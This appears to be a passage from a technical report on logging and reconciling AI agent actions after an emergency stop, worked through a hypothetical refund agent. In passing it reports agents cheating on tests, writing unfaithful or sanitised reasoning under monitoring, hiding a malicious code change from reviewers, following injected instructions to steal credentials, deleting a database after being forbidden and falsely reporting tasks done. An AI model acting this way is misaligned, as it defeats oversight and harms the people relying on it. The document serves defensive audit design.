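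Re-runs are more useful as experiments. The shop could give the saved context to the same model fifty times, with a simulated payment tool, and then do the same without the suspicious complaint. If the agent paid in 45 of the first fifty runs and in two of the second fifty, the complaint very probably mattered. This would be evidence of how the model tends to behave, but the shop would still need the record to establish what it did that afternoon.

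### The dispute over reasoning traces

Researchers disagree about whether to keep a model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain it and list it among the few kinds of material that can help with all three kinds of cause. In one evaluation they mention, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. Pustozerova and colleagues also want the reasoning saved, partly because it can help identify attacks on the reasoning process.

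Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning traces out of the record. They argue that these traces differ between providers and versions, raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be off limits under a provider's contract. Their recorder keeps the action the model proposed, with hashes of the code and the retrieved material behind it.

Some of this disagreement is about purpose. *Agent Flight Recorder* concentrates on disputes over what an agent did and who authorised it. The queries in its simulated investigations are for facts such as which document carried a malicious instruction, which safeguard checked an action and which agent delegated it. Answering them doesn't require knowing a motive, so these investigations can't show how much an inquiry into motive would lose without the traces.

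The July attack is a better test of that. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents had worked out how to generate the "flags" that served as proof of a solved task. From their actions alone, they seemed to have little reason to continue. Wijk and colleagues found the explanation in the agents' reasoning and messages, which showed that they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The investigators understand that OpenAI had not implemented such a check, but the false belief accounts for much of what the agents did next.

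Other records supported some of the reasoning. One agent wrote that it should find a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It then sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that could be traced back to it.

Laboratory evidence gives less reason to trust a model's written reasoning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites Turpin and colleagues, who found that biased prompts led models to write plausible reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. *Mind the GAP* (2026) summarises a related experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning traces mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where the model had used it. If a hidden instruction influenced the refund agent in the same way, its reasoning would omit the instruction more than four times in five, and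 an investigator who treated that omission as evidence against an attack would usually miss the attack.

Training can make the traces less reliable still. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that models trained with monitoring of their reasoning can write harmless-looking traces while doing something harmful. The paper also reports that models don't acknowledge the influence of reasoning that does appear in the trace, which is a good reason to save the original reasoning instead of asking the model for an explanation later.

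What an observer can justifiably infer from the traces alone is still an open question, raised in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026). *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) calls traces an imperfect channel for oversight. The experiments by Turpin and Chen used questions with fixed answers, whereas an agent working through hundreds of steps probably has to write down more of its plan, though it isn't clear how much more.

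*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that audits based on unfaithful traces are unsound. This is a strong argument against using the traces as the audit log, but a much weaker one against keeping them alongside a log of actions. If a trace contains a plan to break a rule, investigators can check the plan against the tool calls, but they learn very little from a trace without one.

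On balance, the shop should keep the reasoning when the provider supplies it and the contract allows it. It should store the text as a payload outside the append-only log and note whether the reasoning is raw, summarized or missing. Because providers differ, the shop should keep each trace with a record of the model version. If the contract forbids keeping the reasoning, the shop would have to rely on the inputs and actions, which are good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of why.

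A recorder could also keep less text by storing a signal used in *Mind the GAP* instead of the full reasoning. The signal marks cases in which a model's reasoning explicitly mentions a risk and the model makes a forbidden tool call anyway. This would work only with models whose reasoning is available, and it would miss any warning phrased in words that the search patterns don't cover.

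## Recording tool calls and the authority behind them

The shop can't count on the model's written reasoning to explain the refunds, so its investigation will depend mostly on the tool calls and the permissions behind them. A payment log alone would not be enough. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that traditional logs typically show that a payment took place without clearly linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or which agent passed the task on. The shop could learn from such a log that it had paid out €2,160, but not who had allowed it.

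### One entry before the call and one after

The recorder should write a request entry just before a tool call goes out and a result entry when the reply comes back. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a simpler design in which each tool call produces one event that includes the outcome, so the event can't be complete until there is an outcome. If someone kills the agent while it is waiting for a reply, the call may leave no trace in the log, and an emergency stop makes this fairly likely.

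If the request and result of each call are recorded as separate entries, the main agent's 40 calls would leave 77 entries. The 37 finished calls have both. Refund 13 has only a request entry because no reply came. Refund 14 has both, but its result entry gives the status as "timed out". Refund 15 was still in the queue, so it has neither and appears only in the snapshot.

When a call has a request entry but no result entry, an investigator knows that the shop's software had allowed the call and was about to send it, and with which arguments. The call may never have been sent, the provider may have made the payment but its reply was lost, or the reply may have arrived just as the recorder stopped. The shop's log can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to ask the provider. A result entry without a request entry means that either the recorder has lost an entry or the call went out by a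 route that the recorder doesn't cover.

When a log entry was written, relative to the action, also matters as evidence. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual draft, not an IETF standard, and is now in its second version (August 19, 2026). A company could meet every requirement of the first version with a log written entirely after the event, and still have no evidence that a check had prevented anything. The second version adds a field for whether the recorder wrote an entry before, during or after the action. It requires an entry beforehand for refusals and for decisions to refer an action to a person. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires one for any action that changes an outside system, moves money or hands work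 to another agent. The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the shop has good reason to follow the rule for payments anyway.

A recorder that writes late can still label its entry as early in the new field, so a reader needs an independent timestamp to check. The draft's use of "success" is also risky. In an entry written beforehand, it means that the agent had permission to go ahead, so anyone who later counted successes would count refund 13 as paid. The shop would do better to write "allowed" in request entries and "confirmed" in result entries.

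A stop should never wait for the recorder, but the scaffolding should hold a refund until the recorder confirms the request entry, even if the customer gets the money a little later. If a call only looks up an order, the shop might reasonably let the agent continue without confirmation and mark the gap. The drawback of holding refunds is that a broken recorder stops them too, which some businesses won't accept for urgent work.

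### The eight fields

Bindschaedler and colleagues divide each event into eight fields. Most of them correspond closely to one of the seven questions.

| Field | Content for refund 12 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The refund that the model proposed | What was the agent doing? |
| Policy evaluation | The €200 limit, its version and the verdict | Under whose authority? |
| Human approval | None needed | Under whose authority? |
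| Execution | The exact request to the payment provider | Which actions did it take? |
| Effects | The provider's reply | What effects remain? |
| Context provenance | The complaint and other material the agent had read | What information had it received? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the scaffolding and the payment tool | Which version was running? |
| Delegation provenance | Who passed the task on, and with what permission | Under whose authority? |

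The stop order and its timestamps show who ordered the stop and whether it worked. None of the fields covers either, but the call entries are a useful check. If a request entry is dated after an agent accepted the stop, the stop failed for that agent.

The tool call a model proposes can differ from the request the tool sends, so the record needs both. For example, the model might propose a refund of €18.00 and a faulty payment tool might send €180.00. If the shop had recorded only the proposal, it would wrongly conclude that the customer had received €18, and if it had recorded only the outgoing request, it would wrongly blame the model.

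*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, describes a scenario that shows the value of context provenance. A developer asks a coding agent to summarize recent issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, reading the developer's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Nobody notices for days because the logs show only a file read and a web request, which are both routine for such an agent. The logs don't link the two calls to each other or to the issue that prompted them.

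Bindschaedler and colleagues propose recording a hash of each document the agent retrieved, the earlier tool outputs that the call drew on, and whether the agent was working in a test or production system. This list shows what could have influenced a call but not what did, because a language model processes everything in its context together. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list tracking influence through summaries and memory as an open research problem. For refund 12, the list might include the customer's complaint, a recall notice and eleven earlier complaints. The shop would need to rerun the agent repeatedly with and without each item to narrow down which ones influenced the refund.

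### The entries for refund 12

The two entries for refund 12 might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```
REQUEST ENTRY 73
Time                14:07:28.412 UTC
Run and agent       run 88, refund agent
Intent              refund €180.00 for order 7731
Policy evaluation   refund limit, version 4: €180.00 of €200.00, allowed
                    total in last ten minutes before this call: €1,980.00
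Human approval      not required by version 4
Execution           payment tool, refund, €180.00
                    full arguments: payload 73, hash 9f2c...
Context provenance  complaint 5120, recall notice 3, order record 7731
                    hash of each in payload 73; production system
Code provenance     scaffolding 3.2, hash 41be...
                    payment tool 1.9, hash c07d...
Delegation          customer-service manager to refund agent
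                    credential ID pay-refund-07

RESULT ENTRY 74
Time                14:07:29.806 UTC
Answers             request entry 73
Effects             provider confirmed €180.00, reference R-60418
                    full reply: payload 74, hash e35a...
```

Seven of the eight fields can go into the request entry, and only the effects have to be added later. If a call needs no approval, the approval field should contain "not required", because a blank could also mean that the recorder failed to capture an approval.

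The running total is easy to leave out, but here it reveals a flaw in the rule. The shop had already refunded €1,980 when it sent refund 12, so another €180 was certain to pass the €2,000 limit. The rule counted only completed refunds, so it acted one refund late. If the shop had only the stop order, which gives a total of €2,160, the rule would appear to have worked as intended, and the shop might never think of checking the total before each payment.

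The entry identifies the credential but must never contain the secret. If it did, anyone who could read the log could make refunds, and the shop would have to replace the credential because entries are permanent. The identifier is also more useful to an investigator than the secret, because the shop can ask the provider for every payment made with pay-refund-07 and compare the list with its own entries. This may reveal payments that never reached the recorder.

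### How other formats record the same call

Chen and colleagues include a sample listing for one tool call, in which a coding agent reads a settings file. They present it as an illustration and say it has not been validated in production. Sharif's draft is closer to a full specification. The table compares how the three formats would record a call such as refund 12.

| | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Sharif |
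|---|---|---|---|
| Entries per call | One | One | One for the call, one for the response |
| Arguments | In full, in a separate payload | In full, with a hash | Hash only |
| Human approver | Identity, time and the prompt shown | No field | Person or system asked, with an optional hash of what they received |
| Second agent | Requesting agent, its event and the permission it passed on | No field | New agent, hash of the task, optional constraints |
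| Material the agent had read | Hash of each source | Labels for how far to trust inputs and outputs | One optional hash of the input |

The listing by Chen and colleagues has one field that the others lack, a count of how often the agent has changed its plan since the user approved it. An investigator who sees a high count knows that the approval may no longer fit what the agent did, though the count doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

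Sharif's rule against storing arguments in the log protects customers, but it would prevent anyone from adding up the shop's refunds or finding those above €150 without the payloads, which the draft leaves to a separate system. For payments, a sensible compromise is to keep the amount readable in the entry and put the customer's details in the payload.

Many developers already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, which has conventions for naming details of generative AI calls such as the model and the tool. It records each operation as a span with a start and an end time. Software usually exports a span only when the operation ends, so a call that a stop interrupts may be missing, as it may be from any log with one entry per call. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that such tracing platforms assume a cooperative operator and don't treat the log as evidence for outsiders. That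 is a fair objection to using traces as the stop record, but the shop can still use the same names and identifiers in its stop record so that an investigator can match it to the traces. The shop should note which version of the conventions it uses, since field names have changed between versions, and add its own fields for approvals and delegation if that version lacks them.

It isn't known which of these formats leads investigators to better conclusions. Chen and colleagues checked ten agent-security benchmarks and found that none assessed whether an audit format was complete.

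### Permissions at deployment and at the moment of action

The shop deployed the refund agent with a credential for the payment provider and a limit of €200 per refund. By the afternoon of the stop, a manager might have lowered the limit, approved one larger refund, or cancelled the agent's task. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat authorization as a state that changes over time and want auditors to be able to follow each change. Surapani and colleagues, whose review covers 89 sources, give the example of a token that has not expired but is no longer valid at step 47 because the workflow has changed since the system issued it.

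A valid credential is therefore weak evidence of permission. It shows that the payment provider recognized the agent, but not that the agent was allowed to make this refund for this customer and this task. The provider might accept any refund up to the purchase price even though the shop's own policy limits refunds to €200. In the Replit case, the agent's access still let it delete the database after Jason Lemkin had forbidden further changes. An investigator who saw only the credentials might think the agent had permission to delete it, while one who saw only the conversation might think it was unable to.

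The record needs to show both what the credential made possible and what the policy allowed at that moment. Each entry can give the policy's version number instead of its full text, as long as the organization keeps the text of every version and never reuses a number. Each change to a policy or permission should get its own entry that states who made it, the old and new values, and when it took effect.

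Suppose a manager had lowered the limit to €150 at 14:05, creating version 5. The request entry for refund 12 would show that the software still applied version 4 at 14:07, so the fault would lie in how the shop distributed the new limit. Without the version number, the agent would appear to have ignored the new limit.

Checking each call separately also can't show whether the total is too high, so the shop needed a separate threshold for the total. Surapani and colleagues found a similar gap for information, which is much harder to add up than money. An agent may be allowed to read each of several sources but not to combine them, and none of the mechanisms they reviewed limits an agent's cumulative use of information by the scope of its original task. They conclude that such violations are found only in a later audit. That audit is possible only if the record shows which calls belonged to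 the same task.

### What the approver saw

If a person approves an action, the record should include who approved it, when, and exactly what the screen showed them. "Approved by the duty manager, 13:52" is weak evidence on its own, because the screen may have read "Process kettle recall refunds?" and the agent may have taken the answer as permission for fifteen payments.

The text shown to the reviewer may also come from the agent requesting approval. In the July attack, one agent gave its malicious code change a harmless description. A reviewer who trusted that description would have misunderstood what they were approving. The record should therefore keep the text and identify which component wrote it.

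Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that production systems attach a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, because a name stored as plain text is easy to invent. If the token also covers the arguments, the recorder can compare them with the outgoing request and detect, for example, that an agent obtained approval for €220 and then sent €2,200.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that someone's key signed an approval, which is achievable, and proving that the person understood and intended the particular effect, which is an open problem that more cryptography won't solve. A copy of what the approver saw is probably the best substitute for the second kind of proof. It also protects the approver if, for example, the screen left out the amount.

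Sharif's draft advises recording a pseudonym or role for anyone who overrides an agent. If five people share a role, it doesn't identify which of them overrode the agent, so the shop should give each person a separate pseudonym and keep the list matching pseudonyms to names outside the record.

### From a person to a second agent

Permission for the e-mail sent at 14:07:33 passed through more steps than permission for refund 12. A manager configured the refund agent, the refund agent started a second agent, and the second agent called the mail tool. Each step should pass on no more permission than it received. If the refund agent had no permission to write to customers, it could not give that permission to the second agent, and the e-mail was unauthorized. If it did have permission, the shop still has to determine whether the stop order, given three seconds before the e-mail, ended it.

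Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and the main agent hands the booking to a second agent, which charges $847 to the user's card. The user's authority covers this flight on this date, up to $1,500. The review found no standard way to pass the chain of authority from the user to the payment, so the payment service receives a valid charge without the user's original request.

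The recorder should write a delegation entry when one agent starts another. The entry needs to identify both agents and record the call that started the second one, the task it received, the permissions that came with the task and when they expire. Sharif provides for most of this and gives a parallel agent its own sequence of entries, to which the first agent's delegation entry refers. Bindschaedler and colleagues link in the opposite direction, by including in the second agent's event the hash of the event that led to it. Recording both links is worthwhile because an investigator may have only one of the two logs.

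Many companies apparently can't reconstruct such a chain. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organizations could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person in all their systems. Surapani and colleagues are careful about whether the figure is representative. They consider a call with a valid credential but no traceable person more dangerous than one with no credential, because the former passes every formal check.

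The chain is harder to follow when it crosses company boundaries. In an individual IETF draft of September 7, 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The fault could lie with the user's own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's. In their architecture, each party records its own part and passes along a shared identifier that lets an auditor join the records. They note that the existing web standard for such identifiers would need extending to cover identity, delegation and permissions. The scheme also requires every party to take part. It would help with a disputed booking but not with a break-in like the one in July, since an intruder has no reason to pass the identifier along.

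### Calls that never went out

The record should also include calls that the shop's software refused. Suppose the refund agent asks to pay a customer €240, the software refuses because the amount is over its limit, and the agent then pays the same customer €180 and €60. The refused call gives the shop good evidence that the agent got around the limit, because the two payments alone would look like ordinary refunds.

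The entry should name who or what refused, because "denied" can describe very different events. In a sample policy by Chen and colleagues, a request for approval counts as denied if nobody answers it within 30 seconds. An entry that says only "denied" would not show that the request timed out, just as it would not show that a stop had closed an open request.

Sharif lists nine reason codes for refusals, including a missing permission, a revoked agent and a repeated request. None covers an amount above a limit, so the shop would have to define its own code, which the draft allows. The draft also claims that a refusal entry written beforehand proves that the system rejected the action before it ran. The entry is good evidence of the decision, but the claim is somewhat too strong, because faulty software could write "refused" and send the call anyway. Only the payment provider's records would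 show that error.

An agent stuck in a loop may produce thousands of identical refusals. The recorder can group them into one entry with a count and the first and last times, if the arguments are the same. If the agent changes the amount slightly with each attempt, the recorder should keep a separate entry for each one, because the sequence shows the agent searching for the limit.

### How much the structure helps

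Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether separate fields make an investigator's searches more accurate. They planted failures in simulated logs, then searched for the relevant events by keyword in plain logs written in JSON (a common text format for data) and by field in their structured events. Precision is the share of search results that are relevant.

| What the search was for | Keyword search | Search by field |
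|---|---|---|
| The safeguard that checked the harmful action | 79 results, 1 relevant (precision 0.013) | Precision 1.0 |
| Whether another agent had delegated the action | 13 results, 1 relevant (precision 0.077) | Precision 1.0 |
| The event in which the agent read a test system's settings | 2 results, 1 relevant (precision 0.5) | The relevant event only |
| The full chain of events that led to the harm | Precision 0 | Precision 1.0 |

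The structured fields achieved this before the researchers added any protection against tampering.

In the first three searches, the keyword found the right event among unrelated ones. One person could read all 79 results in an afternoon, so on a small log the gain is mostly convenience. The copied message board from the July attack had about 1.2 million entries, and such a loose keyword could return far more results there than anyone could read. The fourth search failed because the plain logs didn't contain the links between events, so even a much better search tool could not have rebuilt the chain. This is a reason to record the links.

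The experiment has serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The incidents were synthetic, and the people who designed the fields also wrote the queries, so it is unsurprising that the fields could answer them. The comparison was with plain JSON logging, not a mature audit system, and each search ran on a single simulated log. Part of the improvement came from the query software. The researchers replayed 38 events from five real coding runs, but only to measure the recorder's overhead, and those runs contained no approvals or delegation.

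The perfect scores therefore show that the fields work for the questions their designers had in mind. An investigator at the shop might ask a different question, such as whether the agent treated angry customers more generously, and would then have to read the complaints themselves. A better test would give records of a real stop to investigators who had no part in designing the format. Some would get structured entries and others ordinary logs, and the test would compare how often each group reached the wrong conclusion.

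## Recording unfinished actions and effects on other systems

When the main agent halted at 14:07:31, the shop did not know the status of three refunds. These refunds were unfinished actions, which are tool calls that the agent had issued or queued but that had no confirmed result when the stop took effect. The shop has to ask the payment provider about these calls and add the answers to the stop record.

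### What continues after a halt

Once a payment request has reached the provider, it no longer depends on the agent. The same is true of a message in a mail server's queue, a job scheduled for midnight, a permission the agent has changed and any other agent it has started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that stopping an agent can even trigger further activity, such as a task that starts when a regular signal stops. Responders have to disable such a task before they stop the agent, and in an emergency they will probably know about it only if the recorder logged it when the agent set it up.

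Many developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code, whose cancel function may not stop everything the agent is doing. According to *Airlock* (2026), cancelling a run in version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK stops some tools at their next waiting point but doesn't stop others. In version 1.45.0 of Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue after a cancellation. Killing a process is the only forced stop that *Airlock* found, and it can't recall a request that another company has already received.

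*Stop Means Stop* (2026) traces the difficulty to a forty-year-old problem in distributed computing, in which work continues on one machine after the program that requested it has ended. This would therefore happen even with an agent that never resisted being switched off.

*Safe AI Evaluation* proposes logging all work that each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions behind them, in a record the agents can't change. A shutdown program then uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The proposal is for test environments, but the shop could use the same approach. If its recorder logs scheduled jobs, delegations and permission changes, the shop will have a list of things to stop as well as evidence for later. Short-lived credentials, which Jim Sherlock recommends in IT Brew, would limit the damage from anything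 missing from the list.

### The five status values

Each call in the stop record should have one of five status values.

| Status | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The call never left the shop's software | A place in the saved queue and no request entry |
| Sent, outcome unknown | The call left or may have left, and nobody has established whether it took effect | A request entry without a conclusive result |
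| Confirmed done | The call took effect | The outside system's own record, matched by identifier |
| Confirmed not done | The call had no effect and can't have one later | A rejection or other final answer from the outside system |
| Reversed | The call took effect and a later action undid it | The confirmed result of the later action |

Each change of status gets its own entry, with the source and the time.

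"Not sent" and "confirmed not done" both mean no money moved, but they call for different follow-up. An unsent refund may still be in a queue, and restarting the agent could send it. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) makes the same distinction in a design for software that checks and sends agents' requests to business systems. It also describes crashes that would leave a request with no saved outcome. The shop should treat such a gap as "unknown" too.

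### Why "unknown" is not "failed"

People and programs usually assume that they can safely repeat a failed call. If the shop stored refund 13 as "failed", its software might send the refund again and pay the customer twice. Anyone adding up the afternoon's refunds would also leave out refund 13. Software can apply the wrong label automatically. For example, the engine examined in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* treats a stop during the wait before a retry as a failure.

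*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action after an unclear reply. The study ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with simulated billing, mail and other services, and compared their behavior with a ledger of what had taken effect. After a timeout, the agent received the same error message whether the request had never run, had run but the reply was lost, or was still in progress.

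When only the reply was lost, the strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this without a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose a payment will go through an hour after the timeout. Until then, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. Any rule that resends a lost request within the hour will also resend this one, and the customer gets two payments. Waiting longer helps only partly. In simulations where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents whose software waited an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes.

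The services and delays were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real payment provider. But the proof doesn't depend on them, and it shows that "the provider found no such refund" is not enough to record a refund as "confirmed not done" while the request could still be in progress.

The agent's report cannot replace the provider's answer. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

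### How a request identifier prevents a double payment

An idempotency key is a unique value that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognize a repeat. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) sets out a common way to use these keys on the web. The IETF draft expired in April 2026, but it lists Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and many other companies that already use some version of the idea.

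For refund 13, the shop's software would generate a random key, save it in the request entry and send it with the refund. The provider would store the key with the outcome. If the same key arrived again, the provider would return the stored outcome without paying again, or an "in progress" error if the first request had not finished. A retry with a different key could bring the total paid to €360 instead of €180.

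In Li's experiment, offering keys for every action that needed one lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents that repeated a delayed request with its original key caused no duplicates in 432 attempts. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second. The scaffolding, rather than the model, should therefore create and store the key.

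*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) suggests computing the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. A restarted program could recompute a lost key, but if periods last ten minutes, a refund sent at 14:09:59 and repeated at 14:10:05 gets two different keys. Two legitimate refunds with identical content in one period would get the same key, so the provider would pay only one. A random key recorded in the request entry avoids both errors. It also contains no personal data, which Stripe's *Idempotent requests* advises keeping out of keys.

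Providers eventually delete keys, and after that the same request can trigger a new payment. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a guide for developers, says keys are kept for at least 24 hours in the older version of Stripe's interface and describes a 30-day window in the newer one. The request entry should therefore include the latest time at which the key is safe to use.

Keys also can't be used to detect that two separate requests serve the same purpose. If the agent decides twice to refund the same kettle, each decision gets its own key. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, refunds can't exceed the original charge, but this limit wouldn't stop a second €180 refund on a €400 order. The guide also warns that a customer can receive the money twice if the shop refunds a bank debit while the customer's bank is disputing the payment.

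### Reconciliation step by step

Reconciliation means comparing the unfinished actions in the record with the outside systems' own records until the evidence supports a final status for each.

1. List the open calls. These are request entries without a result, results that report a timeout or server error, and everything in the saved queue. Scheduled jobs, changed permissions and other agents belong on the list too.
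2. Query each outside system, using the identifier that the shop sent with the call.
3. Save the answer as a new entry, with the time, the source and the exact wording. An answer such as "not found" or "pending" also gets an entry.
4. Decide whether to reverse each confirmed action, and record who decided and why. A decision to leave a payment alone needs an entry as well.
5. Carry out any reversal as a new action, with its own request and result entries that refer to the original call.

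After an emergency stop, the query in step 2 must not resend the request. If refund 14 had never reached the provider, resending it would pay the customer while the shop was still finding out whether the agent should have paid anyone. Stripe normally recommends repeating an unanswered request with the same key within 24 hours, but that is good advice only when the shop still wants to make the payment.

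A repeated request may also return old information, because the service returns its first response again even if the situation has since changed (AWS, *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*). Looking up the refund itself is more reliable.

The lookup has to find the right refund. If every recalled kettle cost €180, a €180 payment at about the right time could belong to any of the customers. Stripe suggests that the shop attach its own identifier to each object it creates, so that it can match the object to its records later. The software by He and Yu also requires matching identifiers before it changes an action from "unknown" to "committed", meaning that the change has taken effect. In their tests, it rejected reports with wrong identifiers and left pending actions as unknown. The tests used scripted answers, so they don't show how well this would work with a real provider.

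The provider's terms won't match the record's. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five statuses for a refund, which the shop could translate as follows.

| Stripe's status | Status in the stop record |
|---|---|
| Pending | Sent, outcome unknown |
| Requires action | Sent, outcome unknown |
| Succeeded | Confirmed done, with a later check |
| Failed | Confirmed not done |
| Canceled | Confirmed not done, with a note of who cancelled it |

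The shop needs to check a "succeeded" status again later because a bank can still return the money, for example if the customer has closed the account. Stripe says this can take up to 30 days. The entry should keep the provider's original word next to the shop's translation so that an investigator can compare them.

### The three refunds

The shop queries the provider at 14:20 and again the next morning.

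| Refund | Status at the stop | Provider's answer at 14:20 | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Sent, outcome unknown | Paid, €180 | Confirmed done |
| 14 | Sent, outcome unknown | Not found | Confirmed not done |
| 15 | Not sent | Not found | Not sent |

Refund 13 is the easiest to settle. The provider finds a payment with the shop's identifier and gives a reference number that the customer's bank can use to trace it. The shop's log will never contain a reply to the original request. The new entry refers to the entry for that request and states that the answer came from a later query.

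The 14:20 answer about refund 14 isn't enough, because the request could still be in progress, so the shop adds an entry for the answer and leaves the status as unknown. The next morning, the provider's staff find the request in their log. Their system had received and rejected it, but the rejection message was lost. This is positive evidence that the provider didn't pay and won't pay later.

The shop's software holds every refund until the recorder confirms a request entry for it. Refund 15 had no request entry, so it can't have been sent by the normal route. It also doesn't appear in the list of all payments made with the agent's credential. The shop still has to delete the refund from the queue and record the deletion, or the agent might send it after a restart.

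The shop therefore paid 13 refunds totalling €2,340, which is €180 more than it knew about at the stop and €340 above the limit. The stop order should keep its figure of €2,160, because that was the measured total that triggered the stop. If the shop replaced that figure with the later total, a reader could no longer tell why the stop happened when it did.

The shop may still owe money to the customers in refunds 14 and 15. It can pay them, but only through new refunds with new approvals and keys. It should send the replacement for refund 14 only after the provider confirms that the original did not go through.

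### Deciding on and recording a reversal

If the shop finds that the customer who was issued refund 13 never bought the recalled kettle, it may have until about 14:37 to cancel the refund, because Stripe lets a business cancel some card refunds for only 30 minutes after creating them. That deadline is a good reason to query the provider before the wider investigation starts. Cancelling in time would make the status "confirmed not done", since the money would never have reached the customer.

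After that, the shop would have to ask the customer to return the €180. He and Yu treat every such reversal as a separate action that needs its own authorization and evidence that the original action took effect. If the shop took €180 from a customer before knowing whether the refund had gone through, and the refund never arrived, the customer would lose €180.

The original payment stays in the history even after it is reversed. Li counts a duplicate charge as a duplicate even if the agent later corrects it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The shop should therefore keep separate totals for money paid and money recovered. If the customer returned the €180, the net cost would be €2,160, the same figure known at the stop, so a single total would make it look as if refund 13 had never gone through.

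Some actions can't be exactly reversed. Perez describes an agent that liquidates a portfolio before its owner can react. Buying the same shares back might restore the holdings, but probably at a different price. An entry that labels a partial reversal like this "reversed" is accurate only if it also states what remains different.

### The second agent and its e-mail

The second agent sent the e-mail at 14:07:33, so it isn't among the main agent's 40 tool calls. If the shop had reconciled only those calls, it would have settled all three refunds but missed the e-mail.

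The second agent needs its own stop entries, snapshot and list of open calls. If it had scheduled a follow-up message for the next morning, that job would appear only in those records. The shop should do the same for any agent the second one had started, and continue until it reaches agents that had started no others.

SC Media, a security publication, suggests testing whether a company can trace any agent credential in use back to a responsible person within two minutes. For an emergency stop, the company also needs to trace from the main agent to everything it started. It can test this in advance by starting a few harmless helper agents and checking whether the resulting list includes them all.

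Suppose the e-mail told the customer behind refund 14 that €180 was on its way. The mail provider's log shows that the customer's mail server accepted the message, so the e-mail is "confirmed done". The provider's staff later found that the refund had been rejected, so the message was false. The shop can send a correction, but the original e-mail's status should not change to "reversed", because the customer may already have read and relied on it. The entry for the correction should refer to the original e-mail and refund 14.

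### Effects that nobody can list in full

Some effects spread beyond any system the shop can query. If an agent put a file of customer complaints on a public link for twenty minutes, deleting the link would end access to the original but not remove any copies. An access log might show three downloads from two network addresses, but not whether the people who downloaded the file had read it or passed it on. The record should state what the log establishes, so it should report "three known downloads" rather than "three people affected".

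Changes inside a company can also spread. SC Media gives the example of an agent that changes a database record, which triggers automatic processes in several other systems before anyone notices. It recommends starting with the agent's direct actions, tracing their effects from system to system and assessing whether each type of action can be undone. If the refund agent had wrongly marked an order as returned, for instance, the stock system might count a kettle that isn't in the warehouse, and the purchasing system might then order too few.

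Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it. The shop could work out what the agent had changed if it had the earlier stock figure; otherwise it might see only that the current figure is wrong. Even good records won't reveal every consequence, since staff may have acted on the wrong figure without leaving a trace in a log.

Tracing effects through other systems eventually takes more effort than the likely findings justify. The shop should record where it stopped and why, for example "purchasing system checked; suppliers not contacted because no order had gone out".

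### Closing the inquiry

The last step is a closing entry that sets out what the shop checked, what it did not check and when it ended the inquiry. For the refund case, it might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Period covered | 13:30 to 14:30 on the day of the stop |
| Checked | All 40 calls by the main agent; all calls by the second agent; provider's list of payments; mail provider's log; scheduled jobs |
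| Not checked | Whether the customer acted on the e-mail |
| Result | 13 refunds paid, €2,340; one e-mail sent after the stop order |
| Still unknown | None of the listed calls |
| Closed | 31 days after the stop, by the customer-service manager |
| Reopen if | A customer reports a missing or second payment |

The 31 days allow for refunds that a bank returns late. If the shop needs a conclusion sooner, it can publish an interim one and mark the 13 payments as awaiting this final check.

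"No other payments found" means little unless the entry names the systems the shop searched and the period the search covered. Wijk and colleagues put the dates covered and a statement about redactions at the top of their account of the July attack. A written list of gaps also shows whoever holds the missing evidence what to supply. OpenAI supplied missing evidence to these investigators.

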